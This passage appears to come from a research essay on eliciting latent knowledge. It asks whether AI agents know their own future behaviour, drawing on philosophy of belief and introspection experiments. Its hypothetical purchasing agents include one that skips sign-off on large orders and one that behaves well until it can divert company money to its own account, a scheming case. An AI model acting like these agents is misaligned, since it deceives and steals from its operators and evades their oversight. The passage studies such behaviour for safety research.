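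The 7.3% understates how often one could read the fifth move alone, since a mistake on any earlier move also counts as a failure. But it isn't clear that the model uses this information. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from mazes where the agent or the goal had moved, rather than editing the plans as Bush's group did. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once. The result fits the stricter version of the sixth sign less well than the Sokoban result does.

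Agents built on language models also often write their plans down, in which case an overseer can read step five. The activations may carry less of the plan as the task goes on. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, replayed the same household tasks with and without the exchange in which the model had written its plan, and compared its activations just before each action. In Llama-3.1-70B, their measure of the difference fell from 0.453 before the first action to 0.110 before the second. In Qwen3, the difference grew over time. The fall in Llama is a reason not to assume that an agent's activations contain the whole plan at every step. It doesn't show that Llama forgot the plan, which was still in its context, and Llama's later actions already reflected much of it.

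### How far the exception reaches

The planning exception covers only the choices that an agent's present decision depends on. An agent planning this week's purchases, for example, doesn't need to predict how it would handle an order it doesn't expect. The same limit applied to the vault's predictor, which only had to work out what the video depended on.

Even having to plan for sign-off might not lead agent A to predict its own behaviour. Suppose it also had to book a manager's time a week before any order it was going to ask about. It asked about every order in training, so the simplest successful rule would be to book every time, which requires no prediction of whether it will ask. An agent that followed this rule would book a manager for a £50,000 order and then place the order without asking. Planning pushes an agent to represent its own behaviour only where that behaviour varies in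 ways that affect the plan.

Questions about what would have happened in other circumstances are harder still. Christiano and colleagues raise them when discussing how to guard against advertisements that change people's values years later. In their example, the viewer ends up devoted to making paperclips. They suggest comparing this outcome with the lives the same person would have led after watching other advertisements, since almost none of those lives would end with a love of paperclips. The AI would have to report what happens in each case for this comparison to be possible.

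ARC considers counterfactual questions relatively easy to answer when the AI decides by listing its possible actions and predicting the results of each. They become much harder when the AI is reasoning about other agents that are weighing several options, and ARC explicitly includes future copies of the AI among these agents. The AI might reason in general terms that an adversary exists and what it wants, without considering any particular action the adversary could take. ARC hopes the same general reasoning could answer counterfactual questions, but this may be a step beyond ELK. An AI may likewise have only general expectations about its later self, in which case it has no specific answer to report.

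Experiments on rejected options have given mixed results. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a probe to try to read from a language model's activations where a path it had not chosen would have led. The main test failed. The probe got both cases in a matched pair right 2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a method that used only the text and the model's choice. A later test with tighter controls reached 52.1% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Sion warns that the model may still have had such a representation, since a different probe might find one. Sion also describes work by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues in which models retained information about correct continuations they hadn't used. For now, it seems safer to rely on the planning exception for the plan an agent is following than for the ones it has rejected.

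### A concealed plan and a plan not yet formed

Suppose a pair of more capable purchasing agents both ask for sign-off on every small order. The first has decided to divert the money from the next large order to its own account, and is behaving well until then so that nobody restricts it. The second has no such plan, but if a £50,000 order arrived, it would look for ways to control more money, notice that nobody checks the account number, and divert the money too.

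The first agent has to lie to hide its plan if someone asks whether it would divert the money from a large order. The plan also affects its current behaviour, because the agent follows the rules partly to keep the chance of a later theft. If this helps it earn reward in training, its representation of the theft shows all three of the signs that concern the loss. In that case, the agent knows about the theft it plans, and a successful solution to ELK should reveal that knowledge. The case would be less clear if the agent would have followed the rules anyway out of habit, because the plan would then not have lowered its loss.

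The second agent can honestly say that it has no plan to steal. If it has never considered whether it would steal, it may also sincerely predict that it wouldn't. ELK requires nothing more of it, although it is as dangerous as the first agent once the order arrives.

*Deep Deceptiveness* explains how an agent like the second could come about. An AI may deceive people without having any identifiable deceptive trait. Deceiving them would further its aims, and a general reasoner is good at finding and using such facts about the world. Each thought that leads to the deception may look harmless, and the reasoner has no plan to report until it has put those thoughts together.

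The Alignment Research Center treats behaviour of this kind mainly as a problem of *alignment robustness*, which together with ELK makes up most of its work. A system has this property if it keeps trying to do what its operators want even on inputs unlike those in training. The center's main example of a failure is *scheming*, in which a system reasons internally about its training objective and stops being aligned when it detects that it is no longer in training. A schemer that has already worked out what it will do at that point is like the first agent. The second agent would also fail at alignment robustness, but it may have reported everything it knew.

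In 2021 Christiano and colleagues expected techniques that solved ELK to help directly with AI systems that behave well only during training. They argued that both problems require a way to prefer an honest policy over another that gets the same loss. This argument is about which policy training should select, and it doesn't imply that a trained agent could report a plan it hasn't made.

In an intermediate case, an agent might have resolved to take any safe opportunity to enrich itself without ever thinking about large orders. It would represent a general intention from which the answer about £50,000 follows in a step or two, so it could reasonably be said to know the answer implicitly. Even the second agent may know some of the facts that would later tempt it. An honest reporter could tell an overseer that nobody checks the account numbers, but the overseer would have to think to ask.

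### Two objections

ARC does not offer its seven signs as necessary conditions for knowledge, so a model might know something without showing them. People know many things that have never been useful to them. A neural network might similarly compute a fact about itself as a by-product of other computation, even if that fact never lowered its loss. ARC also allows that a model could show every sign and still, intuitively, not have known better.

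This objection is correct, and it limits what one can conclude from the table. The list is meant to identify clear failures of elicitation, and the sign-off question doesn't produce one. The stronger claim, that agent A doesn't know what it would do, rests on the agent's design. Its whole computation fits into four short formulas, none of which uses *c* as information about large orders. Nobody can inspect a large language model this completely. If a disposition of such a model failed the last three tests, that would be a reason to doubt that the model knew about it, but it wouldn't settle the question.

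Another objection is that an agent which acts reliably must in some sense know what it does. A purchasing agent that has handled thousands of orders without a mistake knows how to handle orders. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished this kind of knowledge, knowing *how* to do something, from knowing *that* something is the case. To turn right, a cyclist first steers slightly to the left. Many experienced cyclists do this on every ride, so they know how to turn, but they don't know that they steer left first and will sincerely deny it when asked.

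ELK concerns knowing that something is true, and a model fails when it gives one answer although it knows that another is better. A cyclist who gives the wrong answer to the question about steering has not failed in this way. Some philosophers reject Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for one to ride. Even on their view, a cyclist could know that a certain practised movement is the way to turn right and still be unable to say which way the handlebars go first.

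Knowing how to do something also implies some competence, and it is hard to see any in what agent A would do with a £50,000 order. It has never handled an order that large, and it would skip sign-off because of the value *c* happened to have when training began. The Sokoban agent is different because its activations already represent pushes it has yet to make. One can find out which way cyclists steer by watching them ride, but to find out what agent A would do with a large order, one would have to send it one or calculate its score.

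## What other definitions of belief say about the same case

Christiano and colleagues meant their seven signs only as a rough guide to when a model knows better. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed fuller accounts of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat knowing a fact as a way of believing it. So on most views, if agent A doesn't believe that it would place a £50,000 order without asking, it doesn't know this either.

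Agent A is a good test for these accounts because nothing about it is hidden. Agents A and B both output "I always ask", but A's weight *c* is 1 rather than 0, so the statement is false for A when an order is £20,000 or more.

### Belief as part of a causal model

Friedl and colleagues define honesty using *causal influence diagrams*. In these diagrams, nodes stand for variables and arrows show which variables influence which. Chance nodes are facts about the environment, decision nodes are the agent's choices, and utility nodes are what training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the agent can observe that variable when it decides. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine influences these measurements but nobody measures it, so the AI has to infer it.

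They treat an agent as a map from distribution shifts to policies. A distribution shift σ is a change in how likely the variables are to take various values, and Γ(σ) is the agent's policy under that shift. For example, if the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, a capable weather agent that learns of this will stop repeating the gauge's reading and rely on the other measurements. An agent is *robustly capable* if its policy is the best possible under every shift.

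What the agent believes is a separate object, its subjective model, which is another causal influence diagram. Suppose someone asks about a variable *Y* when the agent has observed *o*. The answer *y* is honest if and only if

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | *o*) for every other value *y′*,

where the probabilities come from the subjective model. In other words, an honest agent gives its best guess.

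Friedl and colleagues apply this definition to facts about the environment but not to the agent's own choices, so the next few steps extend their framework and are not their results.

Suppose agent A's subjective model is a causal influence diagram with a node for the size of an order and a decision node for whether A asks. Such a diagram contains probabilities for every node except the decision nodes, which get theirs from a policy. So until we add a policy, the model has no probability that A would ask if the order were for £50,000.

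We could add A's actual policy. Under that policy, A never asks for a £50,000 order, so the probability of asking is 0 and "I would ask" is dishonest. But then no agent could be sincerely wrong about its own behaviour, and a mechanical thermostat would believe that it would turn the heating on at −10°C simply because it would do so.

Or we could treat A's future choice like any other uncertain fact and give it whatever probability A has learned. Suppose A puts the chance that it would ask at 99%, because every past order came with a request. Then A's answer, "I would ask", is honest but false, while the same answer from B is honest and true. This option seems better because it allows for honest mistakes about oneself.

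However, it works only if A has a probability to report. Friedl and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that the agent's model and the real environment contain the same variables, which lets them set aside the problem of an AI that divides up the world differently from people. For the purchasing agent, this assumption removes the hard case, because if A's model has a node for what it would do with a £50,000 order, A already has an opinion about it.

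Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their limitations, where they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that "does not map to anything in your world model". Under the current definition, neither side of the inequality has a value for such a variable, so no answer about it is honest or dishonest. Answering "I don't know" doesn't help, because an answer in their set-up reports a value of the variable.

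Even if we give A the missing node, a better understanding of the world wouldn't make its answer reliable. Friedl and colleagues prove that for sufficiently capable agents with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones. An agent has enough information about *Y* if whatever it observes leaves only one value of *Y* possible. But A and B have observed the same things. If half of all training runs start *c* at 1 and half at 0, these observations leave a 50% chance that the agent would ask about a £50,000 order. Even an agent with a perfect model of the situation would then have no best guess, and both answers would count as honest.

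An agent that could observe *c* would have enough information. The company can read *c*, so this fact is latent for the agent but observable for its developers, the reverse of the usual situation in ELK. The proof also relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem that highly capable agents have accurate models of the chance nodes in their environment. The theorem doesn't cover the agents' own decisions.

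Asking only for a best guess also hides how unsure the agent may be. An agent that puts the chance at 51% gives the same answer as one that puts it at 99%. Friedl and colleagues mention that one could ask for the probability instead. That would be more useful for questions like this one, because the company would learn from an answer of "50%" that A's training record doesn't settle the matter.

According to their impossibility theorem, no training strategy based only on behaviour and feedback is certain to produce an honest agent, meaning one that reports the probabilities in its model. The theorem doesn't settle whether the model has a probability for a given disposition, or whether that probability is accurate, so a perfectly honest A could still say that it would ask.

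A lemma behind the theorem applies more directly to the purchasing agent. It covers any two goals that favour the same policies in training but very different ones elsewhere, such as "always ask" and "ask about orders below £20,000". If a training strategy may produce any agent that does well in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal later. A company could therefore end up with A when it wanted B, but the lemma doesn't settle whether A knows which of the two it is.

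### Beliefs nobody has formed yet

Most people have never considered whether zebras wear overcoats, but would say at once that they don't. It is unclear whether they believed this before anyone asked. In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi argued that many apparent beliefs of this kind are only *dispositions to believe*, meaning that people are ready to form the belief when the question comes up. He distinguished these from *dispositional beliefs*, which people have already formed and only need to recall.

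The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates dispositional belief with Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He rarely thinks about this, but he still believes it when he is thinking about other things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this a standing belief, and contrasts it with an occurrent belief, which someone is actively thinking about.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network's activations encode occurrent attitudes and its weights encode dispositional ones. Although *c* is a weight and settles what A would do with a £50,000 order, it gives A a disposition to act rather than a dispositional belief, because a dispositional belief can become active as a judgment. When a large order arrives, *c* leads only to an action, and at no point does A judge that it is about to skip sign-off or that it tends to.

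A also lacks a disposition to believe that it would not ask. If someone raises the question, the part of A that learned from its training record answers that it would ask, so A has at most a disposition to believe this falsehood.

One argument for counting unformed beliefs as real is that they seem to guide what people do, but the same behavior can occur without them. A zookeeper who orders winter supplies doesn't order coats for the zebras, as if relying on the belief that zebras don't wear them. The zookeeper would do the same with no belief on the subject, as long as nothing suggested that zebras need coats. Similarly, A has never warned the company about large orders, which we would expect whether A believed it would ask about them or believed nothing about them.

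Audi's distinction is harder to apply to a large language model than to a person, because it isn't clear what would count as the model recalling a belief rather than forming it. A model can produce "Paris is the capital of France" and "zebras don't wear overcoats" by the same kind of computation from the same weights. Chalmers describes an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But given the opening words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. If the edit had changed a single stored belief, one would expect the model to have named it there too.

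This difficulty doesn't affect the verdict on A, which can neither recall the fact nor work it out. It does affect agents that could work it out when asked, because the question would then create the belief that the answer reports. This hardly matters for zebras, but it might for ELK, where the modified model has to run in about the same time as the original. It would have time to report conclusions the model has already reached, but little time to reach new ones.

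### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

On another family of views, whether something has a belief doesn't depend on what is inside it. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is just to be disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do, whatever kind of brain produces those dispositions. Likewise, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and so on.

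Schwitzgebel defines *belief\** without reference to conscious experience, because whether AI systems feel anything is disputed. A language model believes\* a claim if, roughly, it asserts the claim whenever asked and often when the claim is relevant to something else. The model should also rarely deny the claim or profess ignorance, draw the obvious conclusions from it, and continue to do all this unless new evidence appears. The abstract of Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* similarly describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs.

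Agent A clearly doesn't believe\* that it would place a £50,000 order without asking, because it acts like an agent that expects to ask. It says it would ask whenever someone raises the subject. In the earlier variation where A has to book a manager's time a week ahead, it books the time for a £50,000 order too.

But A would also skip sign-off, and older dispositionalists held that believing a claim means being disposed to act as though it were true. On that view, skipping sign-off might seem to count towards A believing "I don't ask", since an agent that doesn't ask could be said to act as though that claim were true.

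This confuses acting on a belief with making it true. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* recounts Gilbert Ryle's claim that believing the ice is dangerously thin includes telling oneself and others so without hesitation. One could add that it includes skating with care. The ice giving way shows that the belief was true, but it isn't part of the belief. This distinction is easier to miss when a belief is about the believer's own behaviour, because the same agent holds the belief and makes it true or false.

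In an example from Schwitzgebel, a nursing robot rolls straight to the second drawer at pill time. This is good evidence that it believes\* the pills are there, and if someone has secretly moved them, its false belief\* explains why it goes to the wrong place. But the robot's movement isn't much evidence that it has a view about where it will roll. The robot asking someone to clear the way to that drawer would be better evidence of that. Similarly, A's failure to ask may suggest that it treats large orders as not needing approval, but this is a belief about orders rather than about A.

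Behaviour can still be indirect evidence of what an agent believes about itself, if the two tend to go together in agents of that kind. Suppose 50 of 100 purchasing agents are like A, the other 50 are like B, and all of them say "I always ask". When one skips sign-off, we learn that it is like A, but we learn nothing new about what it believed. Now suppose instead that 45 of the 50 like A had believed they would skip sign-off, and so had 5 of the 50 like B. We would put the chance that an agent held this belief at 50% before seeing it handle a large order, and at 90% after seeing it skip sign-off. So the behaviour is evidence only if something connects it to the belief. In A nothing does, because the part that describes A learned from a record that *c* never influenced.

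A main theme of Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* is in-between cases, in which it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that someone believes something. A can fully believe "I always ask" even though it wouldn't live up to those words. Its belief would simply be false, like that of a man who believes he always locks his front door but forgets one night. If "I always ask" instead meant that every order *ought* to have approval, skipping sign-off would count against A's accepting the rule.

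In Daniel Dennett's version of the view, whether a system has beliefs depends on what helps an observer predict its behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dennett distinguishes three methods: applying the laws of physics, working from what the system's parts are designed to do, and treating the system as rational and asking what it would do given certain beliefs and desires. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is hard to predict by the first two methods but follows a fairly simple pattern under the third. Dennett accepts that a good enough chess machine would have beliefs, for instance that its opponent won't give up a rook for a pawn.

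Agent A is too simple to have beliefs under this definition. Anyone who knows that it stops asking for sign-off at £20,000 can predict what it will do with every order without attributing beliefs to it. The view is more plausible for a large model that nobody can predict from its design. But even then, the belief that it would skip sign-off should help predict something besides skipping sign-off. The vault agent in the earlier example passes this test, because its expectation that it will cut the power explains why it charges a battery.

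Theories like these have long faced the objection that people with the same belief can behave very differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is someone who believes it will rain but likes getting wet, so leaves the umbrella at home. Schwitzgebel's account avoids this objection by allowing exceptions and by counting private thoughts and feelings. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject his account, which they regard as the older theory with small adjustments.

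ELK raises a more specific problem. Suppose a model's reporter is a human simulator, which tells people whatever they would conclude from the video. After a theft with a good forgery, it would consistently say that the diamond is safe and draw the obvious conclusions. Judged only by its answers, the model would believe\* that the diamond is safe, even if it had predicted a faint flicker in the video that only the theft explains. One could also count the predicted video as behaviour and call this an in-between case. But ELK exists to catch this sort of answer, so a definition that depends mainly on what a model says is poorly suited to it.

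### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model instead. We can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but it is unclear that a language model would care about winning. Researchers can, however, read and change everything in the model. An agent that places orders gives an observer more behaviour to study than the text-only systems Herrmann and Levinstein wrote about, but their case for using internal evidence still holds.

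"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" looks for a mechanism by which a model marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and uses that mark to compute its output. It sets four standards for such a representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the marks mostly match the truth on questions where the model should know the answer and researchers can check it. Accuracy alone isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that told true sentences from false ones well, but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently found some property that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

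A test of self-knowledge could easily go wrong in the same way. Suppose researchers collect a thousand statements about how A handles orders of up to £10,000. For every statement, "true of this agent" agrees with "true of its training record". A probe that detected either property would score 100%, but the two properties differ at £50,000. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that many questions, including ones about future events, are unsuitable for testing accuracy because nobody yet knows the answers. Usually, nobody knows what a model would do in a new condition either, unless someone puts it in that condition.

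*Coherence* requires the marks to be logically consistent and not to depend on a sentence's wording. Researchers can check this without knowing the right answers, which is an advantage here. But "I always ask" and "I would ask about a £50,000 order" are consistent, and both are false of A.

*Uniformity* means that one method of decoding works across different subjects. If a probe trained on geography could also read what a model takes to be true about itself, researchers wouldn't need test cases about its behaviour. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false statements can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity. Even a probe that worked perfectly on A could show only that A takes itself to be an agent that asks.

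The *use* standard shows most clearly why *c* isn't a belief. Neither agent uses *c* to judge any claim about itself, even though a decoder that read *c* would give accurate and consistent answers about both agents.

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing for use by changing a representation and seeing what else changes. In one of their examples, someone shifts a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, that is evidence it was using the representation as a belief. We can run the same test on A by changing *c* from 1 to 0. A would start asking about £50,000 orders, but it would still say "I always ask" and book the manager as before. If *c* were A's belief about what it would do, changing it should also have changed what A says and how it prepares.

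Uniformity is the weakest of the four standards for the purposes of ELK. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because a representation that people can't easily find or read is of little use to them, and they say that whether a representation meets it depends on the tools available. But ELK is meant to cover knowledge that a model holds in a form unfamiliar to people. A model could represent its future behaviour in a scattered way that no present method can decode, and an overseer would still want that information.

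### Concepts, goals and beliefs

Chalmers argues that we need to know more about a model than which concepts are active in it. We need to know the whole proposition, because the concepts *kill* and *humans* appear in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since it matters a great deal whether a system believes that a war has broken out or has war as a goal. Chalmers's long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes. An entry from a chess game might record the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move.

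A full log may be impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes infinitely many things that follow from it. Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, or searching for attitudes that meet some criterion. A log of A's active attitudes during training would contain nothing about large orders. When a £50,000 order arrived, the log might show that A registered the amount and then placed the order, but it would contain no judgment that A doesn't ask about orders of this size.

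Most theories define what an internal state represents by either the information it carries or how the system uses it. In the first kind of theory, a state represents something if it varies with that thing in the relevant conditions, but *c* never varies within A. In the second kind, what a state represents depends on what it causes, and *c* causes only the action.

Chalmers discusses a case in a real model that resembles A's. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic decomposed the activations of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features and found one that was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept, so the feature may mark a trait of the model rather than something the model represents. Similarly, if researchers found a feature that was active whenever a purchasing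 agent skipped sign-off, they would need further evidence before concluding that the agent believed it was skipping sign-off.

This approach does allow A to have a relevant goal. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat has goals in a thin sense, such as a room temperature of 70 degrees. In that sense, A might have the goal of getting approval for orders below £20,000. Knowing this would let the company predict what A would do at £50,000, but a goal isn't a belief about what goals one has. Chalmers also concedes that nobody yet has a complete theory of which physical states amount to which attitudes, so it will often be uncertain which attitudes larger models have.

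### Where the answer changes

All but one of these accounts imply that A doesn't believe it would skip sign-off. They disagree more about a slightly different agent, which has the same formulas but can run an imaginary £50,000 order through them when asked.

| Account | Agent A | An agent that can run the order through its formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Friedl and colleagues, using the agent's own expectation | Expects to ask | Believes it would not ask, if its model includes the formulas |
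| Friedl and colleagues, using its actual policy | Believes it would not ask | Believes it would not ask |
| Audi | No belief and no disposition to believe | Disposed to believe it, but no belief until someone asks |
| Schwitzgebel | Believes\* that it would ask | Believes\* it would not ask, if its answers and other behaviour fit |
| Dennett | No belief | Belief only if this helps to predict other behaviour |
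| Herrmann and Levinstein | No belief | Belief only if it marks the claim as true and uses the mark |
| Chalmers | No belief, perhaps a goal | A judgment once someone asks |

The answer for A changes only if we count an agent's policy as part of what it believes. This definition has little to recommend it, because every false answer an agent gave about its own future behaviour would then be dishonest, and ELK would require agents to report facts that no part of them has ever computed.

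For the agent that can run the order through its formulas, what it believes depends on whether a belief has to exist before the question is asked. Friedl and colleagues assume that agents make the best possible use of their models, so on their definition an agent already believes anything it could work out from its model. On Audi's distinction, it believes only what it has already concluded. If this agent said "I always ask" without checking, the answer would be dishonest on Friedl and colleagues' definition, but on Audi's it would be careless, because the agent had not yet formed a view.

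## Answering by imagining the situation or by deciding

An agent with no stored answer to a question about its behaviour may still be able to produce one. Agent A could not, because its four formulas gave it no way to consider an order that hadn't arrived. If its developers added a way to do this, it could find out what it would do with a £50,000 order by trying out an imaginary one. An agent that can reason in words could also consider what it ought to do with such an order, and say that it would do that. This answer would be closer to a decision than to a prediction.

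### Running an imagined order

*Self-simulation* means answering a question about one's own behaviour by processing an imagined version of the situation. Agent A could do it in four steps:

1. It takes the amount from the question and sets *x* to 50, although no order has arrived.
2. It runs its usual formulas and gets *s* = −3, as it would for a real order.
3. It holds back the purchase that this score would normally trigger.
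4. It checks what the question asked about. Since *s* is not above 0, it answers that it would not ask for sign-off.

A's answer is true, even though every order in its training record came with a request for sign-off. Agent B has the same record, but its score is 1, so it correctly answers that it would ask. The answers differ because the simulation uses *c*, the weight that the training orders never affected.

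This works only if the imagined order goes through the same computation as a real one. Suppose A instead uses a separate model of itself, a copy of the formulas with its own weight *c′*, which was trained to match A's past scores. Those scores all came from orders of up to £10,000, where *q* was 0, so training did not change *c′*, just as it had not changed *c*. If *c′* started at 0, the copy gives a £50,000 order a score of 1, and A wrongly answers that it would ask, even though the copy was right about every order that anyone had checked. Even using its real formulas, A could answer wrongly if it could not imagine an order larger than any it had handled. If it treated £50,000 as £10,000, *q* would be 0 and the score would again be 1.

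Like the calculator with 123 × 456, A has no answer until it runs the computation, so the simulation creates the knowledge that A then reports. If A gets −3 for the imagined order and still says "I always ask", it knew that its answer was false. If it says so without running the simulation, the answer is just as false, but ARC's standard doesn't count this as a failure. To get the simulated answer, an overseer has to get the model to run the simulation, which takes more than getting it to reveal what it already knows.

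### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of whether language models can do something like this. They asked models about their own responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions asked whether its response would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The models had to answer without reasoning in writing first. To check an answer, the researchers gave the model the hypothetical prompt itself in a separate conversation.

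They asked about a property of the response because a model could produce the response just by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked". On their account, a model that simulates itself computes the word it would produce, then works out the property from that word.

Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, drawn from six datasets, and tested them on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, though for some properties, such as the third word of its response, it still did no better than that baseline.

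A model could improve in this way just by learning patterns in its record, as agent A learned to say "I always ask". To test this, the researchers trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. If only the record mattered, the second model should not have done consistently worse than the first.

| Model whose behaviour is in question | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
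|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the gap can't simply be due to one of them being more capable. More examples didn't close the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

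The models also learned something about how likely their responses were, although they had trained only on the most likely response. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On a task like this, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour. Training for cross-prediction reduced the gap only to 21.3.

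In the experiment closest to the purchasing agent, Binder's group took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these responses answered a question about the model itself. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The fine-tuning is like changing *c* in agent A. An agent that runs its real formulas would give a new answer straight away, while one that relies on a separate copy would keep giving the old one. The result therefore fits self-simulation, although Binder and colleagues only suggest this mechanism and did not look for it inside the models.

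The ability was also narrow. Models did no better than the guesser when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. This fits self-simulation, since a model can probably work out its next word internally but not a whole review. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway it. It was right 74.5% of the time, and a GPT-4o trained on Llama's record was right 76.5%. The training did not consistently improve performance on tests of self-knowledge less similar to the training tasks.

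The six test datasets weren't used in the self-prediction training, but they contained familiar kinds of situation, since a language model has completed sentences and number sequences many times before. A test closer to the £50,000 order would require the model to predict its behaviour in a kind of situation it had never encountered. Self-simulation could still work there, because the model would use the same weights to imagine the situation as to respond to it, but "Looking Inward" doesn't show that it does.

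### Similar models and models of oneself

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so the comparison between them is hard to interpret. Any model may predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models. They gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured its preference directly, by how much more probable it made one sentence than the other, and also by asking it which was the better English sentence.

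If a model has special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's, even after accounting for how similar the two models are. Song and co-authors found that similarity predicted how well one model's answers matched another's probabilities, and that being the same model added nothing. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment on word prediction gave the same result, even on nonsense text where no continuation was correct.

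Some of their pairs were copies of one model trained from different random seeds, which makes them real counterparts of agents A and B. But the copies' direct preferences were so similar that a model could hardly predict itself better than its twin. The questions also asked which sentence was better, not which one the model would write, so a model could answer them without simulating itself. Nobody had trained the models to predict themselves, either. So the null result doesn't overturn Binder's findings, though it does show that comparing two very different models is a weak test of special access. A better test would train B to predict A and then ask about orders above £10,000.

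Self-simulation would produce part of the pattern that Song and colleagues describe. If a model answers questions about another model by imagining what it would do itself, it will be right more often the more alike the two models are. An explanation based on similarity is therefore compatible with self-simulation, but it competes with the idea that a model has some further source of information about itself.

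Later comparisons have also disagreed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data. The questions often concerned long responses, where self-simulation had already failed in Binder's tests. On a different task, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones.

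Success at such a task wouldn't necessarily show introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reserves that word for access to one's current internal states, and prefers "self-modeling" or "self-simulation" for predictions about hypothetical scenarios. Lindsey accepts that a model predicts its own behavior better than other models do, and attributes this to the model's access to its own learned abstractions. To count as introspection, a report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred that state from its own outputs. The report must also come from a representation of the state rather than translate the state directly into words.

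Agent A's simulation would fail this last test. The score of −3 directly produces the answer "I would not ask", and nothing in A represents that it has this score. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the same point about Binder's result in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. A model that simulates its own computation has privileged access to it, but needn't represent its own representations. They compare such a model to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold. The program could be right every time without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

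An overseer who wants to know what will happen to a £50,000 order doesn't need to know whether the model introspects, because an accurate simulation is enough. But self-simulation covers only the case it is given, so A's answer about that order wouldn't reveal that it stops asking at £20,000.

### What an imagined situation leaves out

The purchasing agent's whole situation is one number, so a question can describe it completely. A language model may respond to details that nobody would think to mention. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 responses that a short computer function returned values from 2 to 9, when it actually returned values from 2 to 11. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 responses. A question that described the function without the original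 names would have left out the cause of the error.

In another of their examples, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline when the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when they changed "hooked on" to "love". Other changes in output had no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after minor edits to the prompt. Karvonen's group excluded such cases from their main test, and they acknowledge that some of the remaining effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

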